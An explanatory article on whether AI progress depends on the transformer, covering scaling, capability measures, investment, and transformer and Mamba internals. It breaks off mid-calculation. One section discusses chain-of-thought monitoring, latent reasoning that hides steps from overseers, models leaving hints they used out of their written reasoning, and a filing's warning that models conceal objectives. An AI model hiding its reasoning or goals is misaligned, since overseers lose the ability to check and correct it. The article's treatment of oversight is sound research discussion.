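# Does AI Progress Depend on the Transformer or Any Other Architecture?

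## What is an architecture, and what is the capability trend?

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in 2017. Nearly all well-known language models since 2018 use it, and their abilities have improved steeply over that time. Some people think the transformer made this improvement possible, or that its limits will end the improvement unless a better design replaces it. Others think the choice of design hardly matters, because users and investors pay for capabilities, and capabilities keep rising whichever design is used. People use both "architecture" and "progress" loosely in this argument, so both need definitions.

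### Networks, tokens and training

Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* describes a neural network as a web of simple computing nodes that learns a task from existing data. Learning changes the network's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list.

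Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network works through an enormous amount of text and, at each position, assigns every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Some of the later training has this model imitate worked examples. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage is where Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A reasoning model is one that learned through reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. In *Pre-training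 is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) puts the difference simply, saying that pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

### What counts as architecture

The architecture is the fixed plan that specifies which operations a network applies to its input, in what order and with what connections. It does not include the weights, so two models with identical architectures can encode entirely different knowledge.

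The original transformer, built for translation, is a useful example because Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) listed its ingredients separately in *Attention Is All You Need*. The architecture was a stack of six identical layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation. The data for English to German were about 4.5 million sentence pairs. The compute for the larger version was three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips. The paper also lists other choices, including an optimizer called Adam (the rule that turns errors into changes of weights), a step size that grew for the first 4,000 steps and then shrank, and the random deletion of some signals during training to prevent rote learning. The training recipe is the architecture plus these other choices, or everything except the data and the amount of compute.

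That model beat the best earlier English–German systems by about two points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. The gain came from the architecture and the other ingredients together. Crediting it to the architecture would require an experiment that changes the architecture and keeps the other ingredients the same, and much of the public argument about architectures proceeds without one.

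### From LSTMs to hybrids

Before 2017 the leading design for language was the LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory at each step. Each step has to wait for the one before, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once often has only a few to do. Vaswani and colleagues called this the basic constraint on recurrent models, and the survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) also described sequential processing as the bottleneck that the transformer removed.

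The transformer removed it by relying on attention, an operation by which each token draws on all earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. Researchers had already been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years, and the 2017 step was to drop the recurrent part. Quanta Magazine illustrates the benefit with an owl that spies a squirrel and tries to grab "it" with "its" talons. A network that connects every word with every other can work out which animal each pronoun refers to. One drawback is that the model must keep a record of all earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. Another is that doubling the length of the text takes about four times as much attention work, because every token is compared with every other.

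Like the LSTM, state space models keep a memory of fixed size, which they update by a linear rule at each token, but they don't have to process tokens one at a time during training. Early versions did poorly on text because they applied the same rule to every token, so they could not store or ignore a token depending on its content. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) made the rule depend on the current token. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size, though all these models were small even by 2023 standards. Developers have since built hybrids that mix attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size memory.

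### Three sizes of change

The smallest change is to a component. A transformer has no built-in way to track word order, so its designers have to add a position signal. Vaswani and colleagues tried a fixed signal and a learned one and got nearly identical results. Later models use another method, rotary embeddings. A bigger component change is mixture of experts, which saves compute by passing each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. A writer in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and finds that they do not look very different as algorithms. The writer lists as differences a mixture of experts and newer variants of attention and position signals.

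Changing the sequence layer is more fundamental, because this layer carries information between positions in a text. The move from LSTMs to attention was a change of this kind, and a move from attention to Mamba would be another.

The largest change is to the paradigm, the whole approach. Today, developers train a network to predict the next token, tune it, and then deploy it with its weights frozen. A system that kept learning from each conversation would be a new paradigm, whatever layers it used. Reasoning models added a large new stage of training, and some people call them a new paradigm, but they did not need a new sequence layer.

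"AI needs a new architecture" can mean at least three things. Forbes' *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?* (2023) groups all three together as possible replacements for the transformer. One candidate was Hyena, which replaces attention with an operation that needs less compute and ran a hundred times faster on texts of 64,000 tokens. Another was the liquid neural network, whose inventors wanted a model that keeps adapting after training. A third was the startup Sakana AI's plan to replace one big model with many small ones. Only Hyena is a new sequence layer in the sense used here, and its success would not address the complaint that a model's weights are frozen after training.

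If the speaker means components, the sentence is true but not very interesting, because developers revise components all the time. If the speaker means the sequence layer, the claim is usually about the computing resources that long texts require or about what a model can remember, and researchers can test it by training two models side by side. If the speaker means the paradigm, the claim is that prediction followed by tuning can never produce some ability. Switching to Mamba would not solve that problem, because a Mamba language model also pretrains on next-token prediction.

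### Compute, loss and gains

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training the larger 2017 transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Pretraining is usually measured by loss, the model's average error in predicting unseen text. Raschka uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these errors over every token in the test text. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the errors are 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is 1.39. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, which here is 4, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for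 both loss and perplexity.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to compute, to model size or to the amount of data. The best-known early ones come from Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, who found, as the programming podcast CoRecursive summarizes it, that loss falls as a power law in all three. For compute, the simplest form is

loss = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is the compute, a is a constant, and the exponent b says how steeply loss falls. With b at 0.05, ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. With b at 0.10 it cuts loss by about 21%. A better recipe can therefore help in two ways, by lowering the whole curve or by making it steeper.

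Compute-equivalent gain measures such improvements in a common unit. If the old recipe needs 4 units of compute to reach a given performance and the new recipe needs 1, the gain is 4. The Epoch AI post multiplies this gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". A lab with the new recipe and 10 units can therefore match a lab with the old recipe and 40. When a new recipe only lowers the curve, the gain can be the same at every scale. When it makes the curve steeper, the gain might be 4 in a small experiment and 40 in a large training run. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, and a small experiment will underestimate its gain at larger scales.

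The gain alone is not enough to identify its cause, because cleaner data can produce a gain of 4 just as a new layer can. Epoch AI's figures for "software progress" include both. The gain can also be calculated only if the old recipe could have reached the same performance with enough compute. If it never could, no multiple of compute describes the difference, and much of the argument over whether the transformer is indispensable is about that possibility.

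### Three measures of the capability trend

The capability trend is the rise over time in what the best available models can do, and it has no natural unit. Pretraining loss is the measure most directly tied to how the models are trained. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argued that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so developers should adopt pretraining loss as a common yardstick. The post included OpenAI's own record, which Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe as covering 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code.

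Loss doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, which can change a model's capability a lot. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it depends on the training data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

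The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability from test results. Single benchmarks are poor long-run measures because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to max them out within one to three years. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical fit can estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Epoch AI chose the units arbitrarily, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The index can underrate a specialist model that excels in its field, and overrate a model whose developer trained it with the benchmarks in mind.

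The time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, has the most intuitive unit and, perhaps for that reason, is misread the most. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and that models usually finish much faster than people do.

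Time horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

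The bigger omission is that METR's standard tasks leave out many kinds of work. They come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The standard set has also run out of hard tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that November, warns in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of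 the designs useful.

The ECI and the time horizon both rely on tests that a machine can grade. Developers can train models on anything a machine can grade, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks. Controlled comparisons of architectures tend to report loss, because researchers can easily compute it for small experimental models that would fail almost every task in the harder tests. But the public cares about the trend in capabilities. Inferring capabilities from loss takes a further step of argument, which can fail, as it does for GPT-4o and o3.

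### Three questions in one

Whether AI progress depends on the transformer is three questions, and their answers can differ. The first is whether architecture affects the pace of progress, which depends on compute-equivalent gains and how they change with scale. The second is whether progress needs the transformer in particular. That depends on how good the best alternative is, or would have become with the same years of effort. The transformer could have saved the field an enormous amount of compute and still be replaceable today. The third is whether anyone needs to know which architecture a model uses, and that depends on the person. Someone buying translations can judge them without knowing the architecture, but someone designing a chip for the models of 2029 has to guess which operations those models will run.

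## Who has reason to care which architecture a model uses?

Someone who buys translations without asking how the translator works is one example of a general argument that only capabilities matter. In numbered steps, it runs as follows:

1. Buyers choose a model on its results, its price and its speed.
2. A supplier can change the design of a model while its customers go on using the same interface, meaning the same app or the same few lines of code.
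3. So demand goes to whoever offers the best results for the price, whatever the design.
4. Investors put their money where they expect demand.

The conclusion is that sales and funding follow capability, and that nobody outside the engineering team needs to ask about the architecture. This claim is only about who needs to know, so it could be true even if the transformer was indispensable. Similarly, a household can ignore how power stations work even if only one kind could have supplied it.

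Writers on the AI business tend to make these points separately. Commentary on the plan by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to sell shares to the public links capability to demand. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, wrote that new models seem key to spurring the company's growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed a slower quarter partly to weaker models. The clearest statement of the claim that suppliers can switch is an essay by Sivesh Sukumar on the website of the venture capital firm Balderton (2026). Sukumar wrote in mid-2024, when the second version of Mamba had just come out, that established AI companies can use state space models and are probably researching them already.

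### What buyers choose on

Buyers of the leading closed models have too little information to choose by architecture. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report described the model as a transformer but gave no further details of the architecture, including the model's size, and customers still bought it.

Some of the best recent evidence on how customers choose models comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to Azhar, so customers move to new models quickly. But they don't always move by choice. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, lists among the filing's risk factors the retirement of models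 that customers have built their workflows on. When a model is retired, its customers have to switch to a newer one, whether or not it is better.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz considers that poor growth for Anthropic and blames a period when its models compared poorly with competitors'. He says users disliked three versions of Claude Opus and a rival model, Astra, was impressive. This is one commentator's interpretation of one quarter, and he also mentions complaints about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data and a possible seasonal dip in use.

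Survey data suggest that buyers usually stay with their supplier when they move to a better model. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, reported in mid-2025 that 66% of the companies in its survey had moved to a newer model from the same supplier over the past year, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had changed suppliers. This supports the claim that suppliers can replace the model behind the interface and keep their customers. It also weakens the claim that buyers simply choose the best offer. A newcomer with a slightly better architecture would have to overcome a good deal of customer inertia.

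Buyers also care about things other than results, price and speed. According to Rijo's summary of the filing, Anthropic told regulators that businesses choose Claude partly because it follows written rules about safety and honesty. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company is also in a legal dispute with the US government over military uses of its models, and that it warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. The first premise is therefore too narrow as written, but the argument still holds because a buyer can weigh all these things without knowing whether the model uses attention.

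### How the design reaches buyers anyway

Architecture affects buyers through price, delay and maximum text length. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The saving could come from a sequence layer that needs less compute, a smaller model, shorter answers, better chips or a price cut, and customers don't need to know which.

Delay matters most in speech, because someone talking to an automated phone agent notices a pause of half a second. Cartesia, a startup co-founded by one of Mamba's inventors, sells a text-to-speech model and built its own software for running state space models so that the speech would start quickly. Maximum text length is the most direct of the three effects, because a transformer's KV cache grows with every token and the memory costs money.

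All three are on the price list or easy to measure. A buyer can't easily see how well a model uses a long text that it accepts. A model with a memory of fixed size has to compress what came before, so it may lose a detail that attention could have looked up. Knowing the architecture would warn a buyer of that risk, and so would testing the model on the buyer's own documents, but not everyone can afford to test. Rijo reports that 11,900 of Anthropic's customers have passed $100,000 in spending, while users of its enterprise product who don't write code average under $75 a month. A company in the first group can run its own trials, but a small buyer relies on reputation and benchmarks, and benchmarks full of short questions will not reveal this weakness.

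The argument does fail for one kind of user, the company that downloads a model with public weights and runs it on its own machines. Such a company acts as its own supplier. It has to know the model's architecture because its software must support the model's operations and its chips must have enough memory to run it.

### How easily suppliers can switch

A supplier that changes its sequence layer must also change much of what surrounds it. Balderton's essay lists hardware, training methods and the servers that deliver answers to users, all of which established companies have tuned for transformers. Sukumar expects these changes to slow established companies down and leave an opening for startups such as Cartesia, which had no old system to convert.

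Sukumar also thinks state space models can win in uses such as turning text into speech, where models are already accurate enough that buyers care more about delay, price and whether the model fits on a phone. Sukumar thinks a shift is less likely for general-purpose assistants, where buyers always want the best answer. This makes sense if the main advantage of the newer designs is efficiency. It also means that the second premise holds better over several years than over several months. A supplier can replace its architecture, but if a rival switches first, customers may find the better product elsewhere in the meantime. The supplier therefore needs to know why that product is better, even though its customers don't.

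### What shareholders in a leading lab learn

Anthropic's filing is a good test of the premise about investors, because in it the company had to tell them what could make their shares lose value. By Rijo's account, the prospectus deals mostly with the company's finances and how it is run, and the 40% saving is one of the few hard numbers it gives about its products. Mowshowitz drew ten main lessons from the filing, and none concerns the architecture of the models. The two closest are that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of spending on compute, and that it plans to use AI to build better AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. These accounts show what two attentive readers found important in a document of about 300 pages, and its risk factors could still include a paragraph on architecture.

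Their priorities are reasonable for a shareholder. Someone who buys shares in Anthropic owns part of a company that could adopt a better sequence layer if one appeared, so the shareholder would worry about whether its researchers noticed in time. The compute commitments create some exposure to architecture, because they cover years of chips and every chip handles some operations better than others. But the chips that most labs use can run attention, Mamba or a hybrid, so a change of sequence layer would not make them useless.

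### Money on a particular design

Some investors have backed companies that depend on a single architecture. Etched, a startup that makes chips for running trained models, announced in June 2024 that its first chip, Sohu, would run only transformers. The company gave up flexibility to gain speed, and it would have had little to sell if most developers had switched to another architecture.

Investors have since become keener on Etched. It raised $300 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $10.3 billion, according to Reuters' *AI chip startup Etched raises $300 million at $10.3 billion valuation* (2026). Less than a month later it raised another $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion, in a round led by the trading firm Jane Street. *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* (2026) adds that Jane Street is also Etched's first customer, and that Etched reports more than $1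 billion in contracts. Jane Street tested the hardware before using it, which is better evidence than Etched's own claims, but Jane Street is not a neutral judge because it owns part of the company.

It is unclear how much of this is still a bet on the transformer. A Chinese profile from July 2026, 雷峰网's *芯片商Etched累计融资近60亿，获台积电、辛顿、李飞飞押注*, describes Etched as making only chips that run transformers. But a Chinese trade report from August, CBINEWS's *推理芯片创企Etched再融7亿美元，估值达210亿美元* (2026), says Etched began with chips for particular AI models and later turned to chips that support several architectures. The August report is more specific about a change of plan, and suggests that Etched's circuits are probably optimized for dot products and matrix multiplication. Attention uses both operations, but matrix multiplication is also most of the computation in most other neural networks, so a chip that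 does it well need not be limited to transformers. If the August report is right, the company that had most to lose from a change of architecture has chosen to reduce its dependence on the transformer.

Other startups are betting that something will replace or improve on current models, but some are betting on bigger changes than others. Cartesia and Liquid AI come closest to betting on a change to the sequence layer. Liquid AI's founders include the inventors of the liquid neural network.

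Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) to build systems that deal with the physical world better than products like ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). He is betting on a new paradigm, but not clearly against the transformer, because the systems of this kind that his group built earlier at Meta contained transformers.

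Core Automation is a similar case. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, founded it in 2026 with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is developing new learning algorithms and architectures that should scale better than transformers. Its founders mainly want models that keep learning after release. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) recounts an interview in which they say the next architecture need not discard the transformer entirely. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* also covers Flapping Airplanes, which wants models to learn from far less data and may abandon the standard method of adjusting weights.

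| Company | What it is betting on | Funding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | Chips made for transformers, perhaps now for other designs too | $300 million, July 2026; $700 million, August 2026 | Reuters; *AI chip start-up Etched raises $700m at $21bn valuation* |
| AMI | A new paradigm for the physical world | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Bloomberg |
| Liquid AI | More efficient layers | $250 million, December 2024 | Company announcement |
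| Cartesia | State space models, first for speech | $64 million, March 2025 | Company announcement |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from much less data | $180 million, 2026 | The Decoder |
| Core Automation | Learning after release, and new architectures | $100 million, 2026 | Sacra |

Core Automation's figure is the least certain. Sacra's company profile, *Core Automation*, puts the valuation in that round at $1 billion and describes talks in May 2026 at a valuation of about $4 billion. Axios (2026) reported from a regulatory filing that in August the company was seeking up to $500 million more.

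The rounds in the table, excluding Etched's, total about $1.6 billion. That is a little over 1% of the $141 billion that one leading lab, Anthropic, has raised by Mowshowitz's count. The gap fits the claim that funding follows demonstrated capability. It doesn't show that investors expect the alternatives to fail, because research companies without a product need much less money than companies that serve millions of customers.

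AMI's investors are also paying for capability, but that capability doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's investors can look at its sales. AMI was less than three months old when it raised its billion, so its backers had only the founder's record and the technical idea to go on, and they had to assess the design in order to assess the company.

Large investors can get around this by backing several designs at once, so that they can still do well if most of those designs fail. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, took part in Etched's $300 million round, invested in AMI and reportedly invested in Core Automation. The venture firm Sequoia led the Etched round and also backed Flapping Airplanes.

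Founders can't spread their bets this way. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, and the engineer Benedikt Jenik run Accelerated Understanding, which predicts physical processes such as weather with neural operators, a type of network that Anandkumar helped to pioneer. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), retelling a Reuters investigation, reports that they turned down an offer from the investors behind Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos supports. The offer included 35% of the company and a joint salary of $1 million, which would have doubled after three months. Prometheus went on to raise $12 billion in June 2026.

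Accelerated Understanding claims that its model can take in 5 trillion units of data at once, about 5 million times as much as the leading models of Anthropic and Google usually accept. The comparison is not very informative, because the model is meant for measurements of physical systems rather than text. A company that designs chips or forecasts storms could still care a great deal about the size of the input, but it would be paying for the result, not the architecture.

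### Reading a model's reasoning

People who have to oversee models, including safety researchers and outside evaluators, are in a different position from buyers and investors because part of their job is to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it was trying to do something else. Two models with the same scores, price and speed could still differ in how much of their reasoning a person can check.

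A reasoning model works through a hard problem by writing tokens, each of which becomes part of its input for the next. A person can read those tokens, and so can a second model acting as a monitor. Inside the network, the same work takes the form of vectors, which are long lists of numbers with no dictionary for translating them into words. Researchers can sometimes work out what part of a vector represents, but this takes experiments and usually gives an incomplete answer.

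The architecture explains why so much of the reasoning ends up in the text. In an ordinary transformer, information moves upward through a fixed stack of layers. A conclusion that forms in the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token. A chain of reasoning with more steps than the stack can handle therefore has to pass through the text. On these grounds, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models have to write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks. They add that models often tend to do so on easier tasks too, but that further training could remove this tendency.

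Some engineers see the written reasoning that helps overseers as a defect. In an interview recounted by 机器之心, Anil points out that transformers usually have between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, and he regards written reasoning as a patch for this lack of depth. Producing thoughts one token at a time is slow, and harder problems need more tokens. A network that could repeat its internal computation as often as necessary might give the same answer sooner and at a lower price, but overseers would lose the text they used to read. Market pressure would not correct this, because the buyers in the argument care about results, price and speed.

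Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a model can reason without writing out its steps. Their method, Coconut, takes the model's final internal vector and feeds it straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a word. They used GPT-2, a standard transformer. Swapping attention for Mamba would not by itself hide the reasoning, because a Mamba language model also sends each token once through a fixed stack of layers and can also write out its steps. An overseer needs to know whether long reasoning has to pass through readable text, and can't tell this just from whether the model is a transformer.

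Written reasoning is an imperfect record even when it exists. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The models mentioned hints less often on the harder of the two multiple-choice tests, a set of graduate-level science questions. Copying a hinted answer takes few steps however hard the question is, so the result does not refute the argument that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. But it does mean that a transcript that shows no misbehavior is weak evidence that the model behaved well. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how much monitors can learn from a model's reasoning and consider this when they choose an architecture.

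### Do tools made for transformers work on other designs?

Overseers also study the vectors directly, with interpretability tools that researchers developed mostly on transformers. If those tools failed on every new design, each change of sequence layer would set the field back by years. The early results are fairly reassuring. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three techniques on Mamba and on RWKV, another modern recurrent design:

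- The tuned lens translates the vectors in a middle layer into a guess at the next token, which shows how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer.
- Activation steering compares the vectors from contrasting examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and adds the difference back in to push the model's behavior one way.
- The last technique trained a simple detector to recover the correct answer from the internal vectors of models that the researchers had deliberately trained to give false ones.

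Most of this worked on the recurrent models. The researchers could also improve some of the steering by changing the model's fixed-size memory, because a recurrent model keeps its whole summary of the past there, while a transformer's is spread over a growing cache.

Earlier work on transformers had traced the recall of facts, such as which city a landmark is in, to particular layers and positions in the sentence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) repeated those experiments on Mamba and found a similar pattern. The researchers could also insert a new fact by editing the weights at the right place. They had to adapt one method, which on a transformer involves cutting the attention link between two words to see what the model can no longer do. Mamba has no such link to cut, because information from earlier words has already blended together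 in its memory.

Tools seem to transfer well when they rely on the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which most designs have, and less directly when they rely on attention. These experiments used models with a few billion parameters at most, and they tested whether known techniques still worked, not whether anyone could detect deception in a large Mamba model. That problem remains open for transformers too.

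According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." It also warned that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, much of which its models now carry out, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic attributes the difficulty of measuring alignment to its models' behavior rather than their architecture, but a design that moved reasoning out of the text would make measurement even harder. These risks give shareholders an indirect interest in architecture, which buyers can ignore.

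Chip designers, founders and early backers have reason to care which architecture a model uses, because they must choose before there are any results. Overseers do too, because they can't tell from a good result how the model reached it. Most buyers and most shareholders in the large labs can wait for results and judge them from outside, so the argument that only capabilities matter works for them.

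## How do transformers and Mamba differ, and what can each not do?

Anyone choosing a design before there are results needs to know each one's weaknesses. Most of the weaknesses of the transformer and Mamba arise because the transformer's cache grows with the text, while Mamba's memory has a fixed size.

### How attention works

Inside a language model, each token is a vector. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three learned matrices (tables of numbers) to produce a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes the information that would be useful at this position, the key describes the information that the token can supply, and the value is that information. The layer then computes its output for the token in four steps:

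1. Take the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. This means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A high score means a good match.
2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, and very large scores would put almost all the weight on one token.
3. Apply softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
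4. Average the values of all these tokens, using the weights.

If the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

A language model also blocks out later tokens, because otherwise the calculation would include the token the model has to predict. Each layer has several heads, which run this calculation in parallel with different matrices.

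The table QKᵀ has one score for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Without the blocked pairs, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 scores per head, one of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001,000, and one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. When the model generates text, it can reuse the old keys and values in the KV cache, so each new token needs only one new row of scores, though each row is one score longer than the last.

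This hardly matters for short texts, where a transformer's MLP layers do most of the computation. These layers process each token separately, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

### How Mamba updates its memory

A state space model replaces the pairwise scores with two equations:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is one number from the current token's vector, h_t is a short list of numbers that serves as memory, and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old memory is kept, B_t sets how the new input enters it, and C_t sets what the layer reads out. A Mamba layer does this for thousands of such numbers in parallel. Each update takes the same amount of computation however much text came before, so total computation grows in proportion to the text's length.

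In earlier state space models such as S4, A, B and C were the same for every token. Mamba computes B and C from the current token. It also computes a step size, Δ_t, which changes the effect of A. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the resulting rule as

h_t = e^(Δ_t A) h_(t−1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Suppose A is −1. With a step size of 0.01, the layer keeps 99% of its memory and gives the new token a weight of 0.01, so the token barely changes the memory. With a step size of 2, the layer keeps 14% of its memory and gives the token a weight of 2, so the token largely replaces the old memory.

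This flexibility made training harder. With a fixed rule, the influence of an old token depends only on how long ago it appeared, so a chip can compute all the outputs at once with a standard operation called convolution. That doesn't work when the rule changes with each token. Gu and Dao instead used the fact that the update is linear. Two linear updates in a row can be replaced by a single linear update, so a chip can combine many neighboring pairs of updates simultaneously, then pairs of the results, and so on. The LSTM's updates can't be combined this way because they aren't linear.

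### Two ways to compute the same layer

Mamba's equations look nothing like attention, but Dao and Gu showed in *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) that the two are closely related. Suppose that A_t is a single number, as it is in Mamba-2. Writing out the update for three tokens gives

y₃ = (C₃·B₁)A₃A₂x₁ + (C₃·B₂)A₃x₂ + (C₃·B₃)x₃

As in attention, the output is a weighted sum over all the tokens so far. C₃ acts as the query, the Bs as keys and the xs as values. The main differences are that the As shrink the weight of older tokens and that there is no softmax.

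The duality is that a computer can calculate this layer in either form and get the same answer. Going token by token needs only a small memory, which is ideal for generating text. Building the full table of weights takes more arithmetic, but that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast. Mamba-2 combines the two in training by cutting the text into chunks, using the table within each chunk, and passing the memory from one chunk to the next. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models, the original Mamba was almost three times slower to train than Mamba-2.

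The title *Transformers are SSMs* overstates the result. The equivalence holds only for attention without softmax, and nearly all transformers use softmax. No fixed-size memory can reproduce softmax attention exactly on texts of every length, so Mamba's small memory can't replace an ordinary transformer's KV cache.

### What Mamba-3 adds

In one of Mamba-3's three changes to Mamba-2, each update uses the previous token's input as well as the current one, in proportions that depend on the token. This lets the layer mix neighboring tokens directly. Earlier versions used a separate short convolution for that, which Lahoti and colleagues found Mamba-3 no longer needed.

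Mamba-3 also lets the memory rotate. In Mamba-2, an update can only shrink the old memory, so the layer has trouble with tasks as simple as parity, which is deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. With rotation, each 1 can turn the memory half a circle and each 0 can leave it unchanged, so the final direction shows whether the number of 1s is odd. In tests, Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

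The third change is for speed. When a Mamba model generates text, the chip spends most of its time fetching the memory and very little doing arithmetic. Lahoti and colleagues estimate that Mamba does about 2.5 operations per byte it moves, while an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295. A variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic each time it fetches the memory, but still takes about as long per token as Mamba-2.

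This variant, with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 57.6% on seven standard tasks, compared with 55.4% for a transformer. A basic Mamba-3 model ran at about the same speed as a small Llama transformer at 512 tokens and about seven times faster at 16,384 tokens. But the variant scored 29.3% on one test of extracting information from documents, compared with 58.4% for the transformer. Lahoti and colleagues predict that layers like theirs will mostly be used in hybrids.

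### How much memory each design needs

Consider a transformer with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, which are typical figures for a model of 8 billion parameters. For every token, each of these heads stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes

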